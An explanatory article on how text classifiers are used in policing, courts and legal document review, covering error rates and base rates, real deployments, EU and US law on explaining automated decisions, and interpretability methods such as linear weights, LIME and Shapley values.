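# Explaining text-classifier decisions in law enforcement and the courts: what interpretable features can and cannot justify

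## What do text classifiers do for police and courts?

A text classifier is a computer program, such as a spam filter, that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, usually with a score for how strongly the text fits. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), describes classification as central to language processing and gives sorting mail and grading homework as examples. Police forces, prosecutors, law firms and courts use classifiers on material they have too little time to read, such as crime reports, emails, chat messages and court filings. Many of these programs can also display the words that led to a classification, and a detective or judge may well treat those words as reasons for the decision.

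### From labelled texts to a score

A text classifier usually learns from examples that people have read and labelled. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that fall within the other side's requests, called "responsive" documents, and a large company may hold millions of candidates. Lawyers label a sample of these as responsive or not responsive. A learning algorithm then searches for patterns that separate the two groups, and the resulting model scores the remaining documents. This procedure is called predictive coding or technology-assisted review. *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual way of preparing the texts, in which software reduces each document to a "bag of words", a record of its words and phrases without their order. Each entry in that record is a feature,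 a measurable property of a text that the classifier uses, and one model may have tens of thousands of them. Researchers also train classifiers on labelled police records. CREST's *From narratives to insight* describes a model trained on incident narratives, though it started from DistilBERT, a small language model that forms its own internal features instead of using word counts.

In the simplest models, every feature has a weight. Suppose lawyers suspect a company of fixing prices with its rivals, and a model with invented weights scores the company's emails. It starts each email at −2.0, adds 1.4 if the word "competitor" occurs and 1.1 for "pricing", and subtracts 0.7 for "lunch", which appeared mostly in office chat in the lawyers' sample. An email with the first two words totals 0.5. Logistic regression, a common method for such models, converts a total z into a score between 0 and 1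 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which here gives 0.62. If the same email also contains "lunch", the total drops to −0.2 and the score to 0.45.

To sort texts by score, someone has to set a threshold, the value above which a text goes into the class. With the threshold at 0.5, the first email counts as responsive and the second does not. In *Man and Machine*, a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) ask whether a 45 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of reoffending should count as a positive prediction, and they regard the choice as normative. A lower threshold catches more real cases but raises more false alarms, and data cannot determine how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case.

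Some newer systems don't use a labelled sample. Instead, a large language model is given written instructions about what to look for and assigns a class to each document. Its output is the same kind that classifiers trained on labelled documents produce, and it can be wrong in the same ways.

### Counting the errors

A program that looks for threats in messages can make two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is a harmless message that it flags, and a false negative is a real threat that it doesn't flag. The counts below are invented.

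| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real threats that the program flags, here 90 per cent. Specificity is the share of harmless messages that it lets through, here 9,405 out of 9,900, or 95 per cent. The base rate is the share of all messages that are threats, here 1 per cent. Only 90 of the 585 flagged messages, about 15 per cent, are threats, because harmless messages are so common that the 5 per cent wrongly flagged come to 495. If 20 per cent of the 10,000 messages had been threats, the same program would have flagged 2,200 messages, of which 1,800, or 82 per cent, would have been threats. An officer looking at a flagged message needs to know how likely it is to be a threat, which depends on the base rate as well as on sensitivity and specificity.

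Accuracy, the share of all messages that the program classifies correctly, is a poor guide when the messages it looks for are rare. The program in the table is 95 per cent accurate, but one that never flagged anything would be 99 per cent accurate. Official descriptions often give only accuracy. The Greek Ministry of Justice's *ΕΦΑΡΜΟΓΕΣ ΤΝ ΣΤΑ ΔΙΚΑΣΤΙΚΑ ΣΥΣΤΗΜΑΤΑ* (2026) reproduces a list of court technology maintained by CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice. One entry is a Turkish system for identifying information about terrorist organisations during investigations and prosecutions, which went live in December 2022 after tests with a reported accuracy of over 80 per cent. Without the base rate, readers cannot tell whether the system is valuable or less accurate than one that flags nobody.

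Figures from real use are hard to find. In *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an investigation for the Associated Press, Lurye (2025) found that vendors of school monitoring software do not disclose their false-alarm rates. Records from Lawrence, Kansas, showed that a program called Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents to the school district in ten months. School officials dismissed almost two thirds of them, including over 200 that came from homework. These figures fill in the "flagged" column of a table like the one above, but not the other column, because nobody knows how many real dangers the program missed.

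### The uses, and who acts on them

American courts have accepted classifiers for finding relevant documents since 2012, when Andrew Peck, then a federal judge, issued the first ruling to approve predictive coding. *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026) describes the latest ruling in this line, *Schulte v. LinkedIn*. LinkedIn used a generative AI tool, Relativity aiR, without a training sample to make the final decision on whether each document was responsive, while people checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs disputed search terms and undisclosed error figures but not the use of the tool itself, and the court refused all their requests. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* notes that the order binds no other court.

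Text classifiers have a much shorter record of judging whether crime reports are false. Spain's National Police introduced VeriPol in 2018 to estimate, from the wording of a robbery report, whether the robbery had happened. The tool was meant to help investigators decide, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector*. The police stopped using it in October 2024. Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025) reports that the interior ministry said the tool had no validity in judicial proceedings.

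British police are mostly still testing software that labels police narratives. Avon and Somerset Police used a generative model to classify low-level crimes under the Home Office's counting rules, which tell forces how to record an offence. The Police STAR Fund's *A generative AI platform for policing* reports an accuracy of over 96 per cent, but the force has yet to build a production version. Katz (2026), a government minister, wrote to a fellow peer that forces are trialling "semi-automated" classification of crime reports. Some programs read police reports without a trained classifier. *Ontology for Policing* (Srbinovska, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes research at the police department of Rochester, New York, that used a language parser and hand-built rules to extract facts from 450 property-crime reports, so that a reader can trace each fact back to its sentence.

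California already has a large deployment, which works at the level of single words. State law requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision from a police narrative with the signs of race removed. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) describe their own program, bc2, which uses a language model to identify the words that reveal race, since "black" may describe a suspect or a car. Prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. The program also removes addresses and neighbourhoods, which the law leaves in. These are proxies, features that predict something only because they are correlated with it. Removing them, along with some further physical details, eliminated 43.1 per cent of the clues to the arrested person's race that remained after the redactions required by law.

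Programs that flag threats are in daily use, and both false alarms and missed threats harm people. In Tennessee in 2023, Lurye reports, police arrested a 13-year-old girl after Gaggle flagged an offensive joke in a chat with her classmates. In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, flagged a user's account, and the company banned it but did not call the police. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told the Canadian government by letter that staff had reviewed the account and seen no "credible and imminent planning" that would justify a call. The following February, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The miss occurred in the staff review, not the automated flagging, and OpenAI has since loosened its threshold for referring accounts to the police enough that it would now refer this one.

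Predicting judgments remains largely a research subject. A team at University College London predicted over 500 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 79 per cent accuracy. Euronews (2019) reported the result alongside a former judge's doubts about how good 79 per cent is. Outcome prediction is rare among the 176 tools in CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026). The list that the Greek ministry copied has four entries under that heading, and two of those are Italian university projects that organise past case law. Prometea, an Argentine prosecutors' tool that "aims at predicting outcomes", appears under other headings in the same list, so the count is a little low. Courts more often use classifiers to sort their caseload. A higher regional court in Germany has OLGA, which groups lawsuits over diesel emissions by their facts, though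 judges still decide each case. The court had more than 13,000 of these lawsuits pending in October 2022.

Text classifiers are also used to identify who wrote a text and to detect whether a machine wrote it. Authorship attribution compares a disputed text with the known writings of candidates, often by measuring the frequency of small words that writers choose without thinking. Linguists have long presented such comparisons in court as expert witnesses. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) reviews newer automated methods. In one, a language model picked the right author out of ten about 85 per cent of the time on film reviews and blogs. Those were tidy research collections, and a single anonymous letter is a different kind of evidence. Detectors of machine-written text are less suited to court. Mikros reports high false-positive rates for people who write English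 as a second language, and simple evasions, such as swapping a letter for a lookalike from another alphabet, can defeat them.

### Advice and decisions, models and explanations

An advisory system gives its output to a person who then decides, while a deciding system's output takes effect unless someone intervenes. CEPEJ knows of no justice system in which decision-making is fully automated without human supervision, but that supervision can be light. Relativity aiR is a deciding system for documents, because any document it rejects is left out of the handover unless it falls in a sample that a person checks. Socrates, at Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, is an advisory system that recommends an action on each appeal, and a member of the court then rules. Other systems fit neither description neatly. The redaction program in California doesn't decide the charge, but it determines what the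 prosecutor can read. Gaggle only sends alerts, but Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which leaves little time for anyone to consider an alert before an arrest.

Even a very good prediction does not settle what a judge should decide. *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges* makes this point in a heading, "AI predicts; it does not conclude." Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish between the outcome, the prediction of it and the judge's decision. They note that a judge may know things about the person that no database holds, and may also weigh deterrence or retribution, which are not part of a forecast.

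Explanations also differ in where they come from. A directly readable model's own parameters serve as its explanation. The price-fixing model above is readable because it consists of only four numbers. Nobody can read a neural network that way, so a separate procedure has to compute an explanation afterward, called a post-hoc explanation. Two widely used methods, LIME and Shapley values, estimate how much each word contributed to a score. Mahoney and colleagues preferred to show lawyers a rationale, a short passage identified as the basis for the classification, because they thought a list of thousands of word weights wouldn't help someone reading a contract.

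An explanation can cover one prediction, such as "the word 'lunch' took 0.7 off this email's score", or the whole model, as the full list of weights does. If nobody can read the model directly, a summary over many cases has to serve as the whole-model explanation. *Statistical Crime Linkage* (2025) gives an example from British policing. Its model uses 51 coded features of the cases to judge whether two romance frauds belong together, and the study ranks those features by their Shapley values. The total amount stolen is among the most influential and "persistent communication" among the least. The ranking can show a police force which features the model relies on in general, but not why it linked two particular cases. The low rank of persistent communication means that it does little to separate linked pairs from unlinked ones, but it could still be a feature of nearly every romance fraud.

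The email containing "lunch" scored 0.45, below the threshold. A reviewer who opens it sees that word marked as the reason it was excluded. The display is correct, because the email would have scored 0.62 without the word. But the lawyers are looking for emails like this one, which invites a competitor to discuss pricing over lunch. What can a reviewer justifiably conclude from seeing the words behind a score?

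## Why should a system that only advises a person show its reasoning?

The reviewer who opens the email about pricing over lunch can correct the classifier's mistake because she can read the text and see which word lowered its score, but an official who receives only a score cannot. Legal scholars and computer scientists have given five main reasons why an advisory system should show its reasoning, even though the official makes the final decision and can give her own reasons for it. Each of the five calls for a different kind of information.

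### What the explanation is for

Someone who receives advice has to decide how much weight to give it. Suppose a detective doubts a robbery report because it is short and vague, and a classifier then scores it as probably false. If the score was high because the report was short, treating it as a second sign of lying counts the same fact twice. The detective therefore needs to know which features moved this score, what the classifier had no access to (camera footage, for instance), and how often it is wrong on reports like this one. People often take advice without knowing these things. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, note that light regulation of AI rests on the assumption that users will apply common sense, and they point to drivers who crashed while following wrong GPS directions.

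The person affected by a decision needs to be able to contest it. If the phrase that raised the score came from an interpreter's translation, the woman who reported the robbery can point this out only if she knows which phrase it was. She also needs to know whether the result would have been different without it. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, contrast court tools that explain only the system as a whole with tools that explain each output. ADELE, a pilot system that predicts case outcomes for Italian and Bulgarian judges, offers only a general explanation. INACIA, a Brazilian system that sorts cases by whether they are grounded in law, gives specific reasons for each case. A specific explanation helps a litigant only if it is faithful, that is, if it accurately describes what the model did, because otherwise she rebuts something that played no part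 in the result.

A court that reviews the decision months later needs a record of the program's version, the text it processed, the score, the threshold, what the official saw on the screen and what the official wrote. The version matters because the same text may score differently after an update. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights already entitles litigants to a reasoned judgment and to see the material before the court. Metikoš and van Domselaar found no case law on how these rights apply to AI that assists judges.

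Explanations can also expose errors and discrimination, but rarely in a single case. If a classifier raises the score of reports that mention a certain street, the street name looks harmless in any one report, and only someone who compares scores and outcomes across many people can discover that street names are a proxy for ethnicity, much as addresses revealed race in the Californian charging files. An auditor therefore needs scores and outcomes for each group as well as the features. Under American law on jury selection, employment and housing, according to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, statistical evidence that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender can be enough to make the decision-maker explain it.

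The fifth reason is that people who know they will have to write down their reasons tend to decide more slowly and avoid conclusions they could not defend. To have this effect, the official must write her own statement, including why she followed or rejected the score. A printout of highlighted words is no substitute. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that having to explain takes time and can make decisions worse as well as better. Newly qualified doctors explain their diagnoses to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors mostly do not. In their view, society demands an explanation when a decision affects someone else, someone could act on the discovery of an error, and there is some reason to suspect one. By these criteria, a tool that rates a complainant's credibility needs explaining far more than one that sorts invoices.

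### Whether a human decision-maker is enough

Software that advises an official arguably needs no more explanation than a search engine does if the official, who answers for the decision, can check the output directly. A lawyer who opens an email that a classifier marked as responsive can read it and decide for herself, and the highlighted words only save her time. But rereading a robbery report does not reveal whether the robbery happened. A detective given an unexplained score can accept or ignore it, but cannot tell from the score which would be a mistake. Direct checking also fails for emails the software filters out, since people do not usually read those below the threshold.

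The official may also have less influence over the decision than it appears. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a German credit agency argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the lending decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A system's advice can therefore count as the decision if it largely determines the outcome.

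### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies, most public bodies and courts that hear civil cases. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. For these decisions, Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Metikoš and van Domselaar conclude that these rights would apply to a robot judge but not to the assistive tools that courts use. *SCHUFA* narrows this gap in protection somewhat, although the case concerned a lender, not a judge.

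The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, not the GDPR, applies when police and prosecutors handle personal data to investigate or prosecute crimes. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Unlike the GDPR's right of access, the Directive's does not cover the "logic involved" in such decisions. The Directive mentions an explanation only in its preamble, as one of the safeguards. Article 11 does not apply if an officer genuinely reviews a score before acting on it, so the Directive offers little to people whom the police judge with the help of an advisory classifier.

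The EU's AI Act goes further, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, which Annex III lists by field. The law enforcement entry covers polygraphs and similar tools, as well as tools that assess a person's risk of offending or becoming a victim, evaluate the reliability of evidence, or profile people during investigations. The justice entry covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Listed systems are exempt if they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but never if they profile people. The examples below come from two European Commission guidance pages, *Law Enforcement* and *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

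| What the system does | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Assesses a witness's credibility from the consistency of statements | High-risk |
| Estimates the risk of domestic violence from victim statements and police reports | High-risk |
| Flags people as potential extremists from their online posts | High-risk |
| Drafts a judgment or its reasoning | High-risk |
| Sorts evidence into categories without affecting how anyone judges its reliability | Listed but exempt |
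| Sorts incoming claims by type of case | Listed but exempt, unless it also makes recommendations on admissibility |
| Links police reports that may describe one offender's crimes | Not listed |

A tool like VeriPol, which estimated whether robbery reports were false, would probably belong with the first example. OLGA, which groups German diesel lawsuits by their facts, would probably be exempt. Document review by a company's lawyers is not on the list, because the entry for justice covers only systems used by judicial authorities or people acting for them, and similar systems in out-of-court dispute resolution. These boundaries may still shift, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) went out for consultation. The duties described next apply only to high-risk systems, so a program that wrongly links two frauds could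 send detectives after the wrong person without being subject to any of them.

Two of the duties serve the people who use the system. Article 13 requires makers to design it so that its operation is transparent enough for users to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

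According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can demand an explanation when an authority or company makes a decision about them "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if the decision was not solely automated. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention features or weights, so a police force might satisfy it by writing that a tool had rated a statement as unreliable and that this, together with the absence of camera footage, led it to close the case. EU or national law can make exceptions, and the article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

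The data protection rules have applied since 2018. The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. Public authorities whose systems are already in service by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly change the design.

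The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so the article takes effect on the Act's general starting date, which the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives as 2 August 2026. It is doubtful that anyone can rely on it yet, because the right exists only for high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, is among the postponed provisions. The transitional rule for older systems also appears to suspend the whole Act for them, including Article 86.

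### Two rulings of the EU Court of Justice

*Ligue des droits humains* (2022) addressed advice that nobody can explain, though the case concerned airline passengers rather than texts. Under an EU directive, police units compare passenger records with databases and with criteria fixed in advance, and a person must review every match before the police act on it. The Court noted that at least five out of six people whom the automated comparison flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. It ruled that the units may not use self-learning systems that change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The judges reasoned that such opaque technology might make it impossible to understand why a program had produced a match. That would defeat the purpose of the human review and could deprive passengers of an effective remedy in court, particularly if they wanted to argue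 that the match was discriminatory.

The Court also ruled that before any lawsuit, the authorities can keep the criteria secret, but the passenger must be able to understand how they work well enough to decide whether to sue. Once the case is in court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the programs, and so must the passenger, unless state security prevents it. The ban does not cover a classifier whose weights stay fixed after training, but the reasoning about opacity still applies, because fixing a neural network's weights does not make it easier to read.

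In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court found that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of such decisions, mainly so that they can contest the result. The company that does the scoring must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

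A list of ten thousand word weights from a text classifier would fail this test. A statement that the email would have scored 0.62 instead of 0.45 without the word "lunch" comes much closer to passing. The requirement to describe what the company actually did also appears to exclude merely plausible explanations.

### A secret score in Wisconsin

In the best-known American case, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent, and a Wisconsin judge sentenced him to six years in prison. The judge had seen a report that rated Loomis as high-risk. It came from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending from a questionnaire and criminal records, rather than by classifying text. The program's maker refused to disclose how it weighs these factors, calling this a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of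 information that had contributed to his sentence.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal because it found that he could check the answers and records used to produce his COMPAS score, and that the sentencing judge had independent grounds for the sentence. Judges may still use COMPAS if the score does not determine the sentence and they explain which other factors support the sentence. They must also receive written warnings that the weights are secret, that nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about how the program classifies minority offenders.

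Access to the inputs lets a defendant correct a wrong entry, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else, but it does not help when the program weighs a correct entry badly. A judge who reads the warnings knows to be careful but not whether this particular score is too high. A judge influenced by the score can still meet the requirement of independent grounds by writing a full set of reasons that does not mention the score. One member of the court, Shirley Abrahamson, agreed with the result but complained that the court had struggled to understand how the program worked.

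### Doubts about explanations

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, argue that explanations from machines cannot do what reasons do in law. They identify four purposes of legal reason-giving: better and more just decisions, due process, respect for the people involved as autonomous agents, and the authority of the decision-maker. They argue that giving reasons improves decisions because people worry about their reputation and about criticism on appeal, and an algorithm has no such worries. For due process, methods such as LIME and Shapley values supply only clues that an expert has to interpret, and a company in dispute with the person affected has an incentive to manipulate the explanation. They also question whether a machine can show anyone respect. Machine explanations do, in their view, serve the fourth purpose, authority, very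 well, because a fluent explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong answer. They cite a 2017 survey which found that research on persuading users and gaining their trust had risen sharply, while research on showing how systems work had levelled off or declined.

Much of this argument assumes that a machine has replaced the human decision-maker. When software only advises, a judge or officer still has a reputation to protect and can still treat the person in front of them with respect. The objection to approximate explanations is also weaker for a directly readable model, because a defence expert can check its few weights exactly. Doshi-Velez and colleagues thought AI systems could generally provide the kind of explanation the law demands of people, though doing so would sometimes be burdensome. The worry about authority is harder to answer. An official can make a weak decision look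 well founded by attaching a list of highlighted words, whether or not those words support it.

Other critics deny that machines pose a special problem. In *The black box problem revisited*, Brożek, Furman and colleagues (2023) argue that the human mind is harder to understand than an algorithm. Engineers know how a learning algorithm searches for patterns, even if they cannot say which pattern produced a given result, whereas psychologists have only an outline of how people decide. They suggest that people accept a judge's decision because they are used to explaining one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires, and cannot explain an algorithm that way. They add that people want algorithms to find what humans would miss, but then distrust the results for being unexpected.

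Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, reach a similar position from administrative law. They argue that what matters is whether an institution can give good legal reasons for its decision, not what went on in an official's head. They are replying to the legal scholars Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who hold that the decision-maker's actual reasons matter legally, and that people, unlike black boxes, can be asked for them.

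Slosser and Olsen are right that a judge's private motives neither justify nor invalidate a judgment, but an advisory classifier is more like a witness than a judge. If a judgment rests partly on the claim that a report is probably false, the losing party has to be able to test that claim, just as a lawyer would ask an expert witness for the basis of an opinion. The comparison with the human mind also leaves out how easily software can be tested. Anyone with access to a fixed classifier can delete a word from a report and see whether the score changes, but nobody can rerun a judge's decision with one sentence of the testimony removed.

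## How is a classifier's prediction traced to particular words?

The simplest way to trace a score to a particular word is to delete the word and rerun the classifier, as with "lunch" in the price-fixing email. But single deletions can mislead. Suppose a message contains both "kill" and "murder", and a classifier gives 0.9 to any text with at least one of these words and 0.1 to any other. Deleting either word alone leaves the score at 0.9, so neither appears to matter. Researchers have therefore developed several other methods, which measure different things even though their results are often displayed the same way, as coloured words.

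| Method | What it measures | Work for one text |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a linear model | What each word adds to the model's total | Almost none |
| LIME | The short weighted word list that best imitates the model when words are missing at random | Thousands of runs of the model |
| Shapley values | What each word adds on average, over every order in which the words could be added | Doubles with each extra word, unless estimated from a sample |
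| Integrated gradients | Each word's share of the change in output between a blank input and the text | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| Attention weights | How heavily one layer of a network draws on each word's position | Almost none |
| Counterfactual edits | The smallest change to the text that changes its class | One run for each edit tried |
| Rationale extraction | The passage that best supports the class | One run for each candidate passage |

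### The weights of a linear model

Take an invented threat classifier that uses logistic regression, like the price-fixing example, and only two words:

z = −2.0 + 1.8 × kill + 0.9 × tonight

Each word counts as 1 if it occurs in the message and 0 if it doesn't. A message with both words has a total z of 0.7, which the logistic formula converts to a probability p of about 0.67.

A word's weight is added to the total, not to the probability, so its effect on the probability depends on the rest of the message. Adding "kill" to a message that contains neither "kill" nor "tonight" raises the probability of a threat from 0.12 to 0.45, a gain of 0.33. If the message already contains "tonight", adding "kill" raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.67, a gain of 0.42. Whatever else the message contains, "kill" multiplies the odds of a threat, p / (1 − p), by e^1.8, or about 6, and "tonight" multiplies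 them by about 2.5.

This reading is exact, but the model does not use word order or context. "I'm going to kill it on stage tonight" scores 0.67, and so does "I would never kill anyone, least of all tonight". Developers can add phrases such as "kill you" as features, which captures some word order and context but makes the list of weights much longer.

Correlated words make individual weights hard to interpret. Suppose "gun" and "shoot" always occurred together in the training messages. Any two weights with the same sum would fit those messages equally well, so the model might give each word a weight of 1.0, or give "gun" 2.0 and "shoot" 0. An analyst who saw the zero might conclude that "shoot" has nothing to do with threats. A new message containing only "shoot" would also score differently under the two versions.

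A weight also means little without knowing how the program measures the word. If the program counts occurrences and "kill" has a weight of 1.8, a message that uses it three times gets 5.4 from that word. Many programs instead use the word's share of the text. One "kill" then has a value of 0.1 in a ten-word message and 0.01 in a hundred-word message, so a weight of 18 adds 1.8 to the short message's score and 0.18 to the long one's. To explain a single document, Mahoney and colleagues therefore multiply each word's weight by its value in that document.

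Another common scale, TF-IDF, multiplies a word's frequency by the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word, so a word found in every document gets a weight of zero. Tinarrage, Ennes and colleagues (2025) used it in *Empirical analysis of binding precedent efficiency in Brazilian Supreme Court* to find decisions that concern five of the court's binding precedents, after removing explicit citations so that the models had to rely on the subject matter. A linear model matched or beat Longformer, a neural network for long texts, on four of the five precedents. The words it weighted most heavily for the precedent on handcuffing were close to what a lawyer would choose, with "handcuffs" first, followed by "handcuffed", "use", "nullity" and "court hearing". A readable model can therefore be as accurate as a neural network, at least when a subject has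 its own vocabulary.

### LIME

For models that nobody can read, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates the model near one text with a small linear model. It works as follows:

1. Delete random sets of words from the text to make thousands of altered versions.
2. Run the classifier on each version and record the score.
3. Give each version a weight according to how similar it is to the original.
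4. Fit a linear model that predicts the scores from which words are present, using at most K words.
5. Report the coefficients of that linear model as the explanation.

LIME fits the linear model g that minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over the altered versions z, where f(z) is the classifier's score and π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²) is the similarity weight. D is the distance between the version and the original, and σ determines how quickly the weight falls as D grows.

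The threat classifier's message has only four versions to try, which score 0.67, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.12. If all four count equally, the best linear fit gives "kill" 0.37 and "tonight" 0.17. These numbers differ from the model's weights of 1.8 and 0.9 because they describe changes in probability rather than log-odds. Both sets are correct, but opposing expert witnesses who each quoted a different set would appear to be describing different programs.

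Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to expose a bad classifier. They had trained a model to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94 per cent of the test messages. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal that this proxy would have failed on messages from anywhere else.

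The time needed to explain a prediction depends on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered versions of the input. Tinarrage and colleagues, after much optimisation, needed 53 milliseconds per document to run Longformer on a graphics processor. At that rate, running 5,000 versions of one court decision would take more than four minutes.

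LIME's deletions leave broken sentences such as "I will you tonight". Such sentences may be absent from the classifier's training data, so its scores for them may be a poor guide to how it handles normal text. *LIME-LLM* (2026) proposes probing models with fluent altered sentences instead. LIME also removes every occurrence of a word at once, so its result cannot show that a word mattered in one sentence but not in another. If the classifier responds to negation or to combinations of words, a sum of separate word effects may describe it badly even near the original text. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested measuring how well the linear model fits and showing users the result.

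Because LIME deletes words at random, two runs on the same text can also produce different lists. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrated sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, also refer to documented instability across repeated runs. A police force that keeps a LIME explanation on file should therefore record the settings and the random seed, the number that makes a run repeatable.

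### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method that uses Shapley values to explain predictions by treating the features as players and the model's output as the payoff.

Suppose a neural network gives a message 0.1 if it contains neither "burn" nor "house", 0.3 with only "burn", 0.2 with only "house", and 0.8 with both. Starting from neither word, "burn" adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes after "house", which averages 0.4. "House" adds 0.1 or 0.5, which averages 0.3. The two values sum to 0.7, exactly the difference between 0.8 and 0.1. For a text with n words, the value of word i is

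φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S of the other words, f(S) is the model's output when only those words are present, and |S| is their number. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the words in S come before i.

Separately, "burn" adds 0.2 to the score and "house" adds 0.1. The remaining 0.4 arises only when they occur together, so the Shapley values of 0.4 and 0.3 overstate what each word does on its own. A different model that scored 0.1 with neither word, 0.5 with "burn", 0.4 with "house" and 0.8 with both would have no such combined effect, yet its Shapley values would be the same. An officer who saw these values could not tell whether a message with "burn" alone would score 0.3 or 0.5. LIME, with all versions counted equally, also gives 0.4 and 0.3 for the first model, but its linear fit misses each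 of the four scores by 0.1, which is at least a sign that the two values leave something out.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only way to divide a prediction into separate feature effects that meets three conditions. One is that the effects add up exactly to the prediction. Another is that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, the effect assigned to it does not fall. This is a reason to prefer Shapley values to other sums of word effects, but a sum may still describe the model poorly.

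Most models cannot run on a text with gaps, so someone also has to decide how to represent a missing word. Programs may delete the word, replace it with a blank marker or average over words from other texts. Compared with an empty message, "kill" and "tonight" contribute 1.8 and 0.9 to the threat classifier's total. Compared with an average message from a collection in which 10 per cent contain "kill" and 20 per cent contain "tonight", they contribute 1.62 and 0.72. These figures follow from Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models, which multiplies a feature's weight by the difference between its value and its average, and assumes that the features are independent.

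Words are rarely independent, and software that ignores this tests unrealistic texts, such as ones that keep "Scotland" but swap "Yard" for a random word. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) found that correlated features distort both SHAP and LIME. It also compared four models of similar accuracy that used health records, not text, to identify people who had had a heart attack. SHAP ranked body mass index third in one model and last in two others. For one person, LIME counted alcohol consumption as evidence for a heart attack in two models and against it in the other two. Because these explanations describe only how each model used the records, they can't show how alcohol affects the heart.

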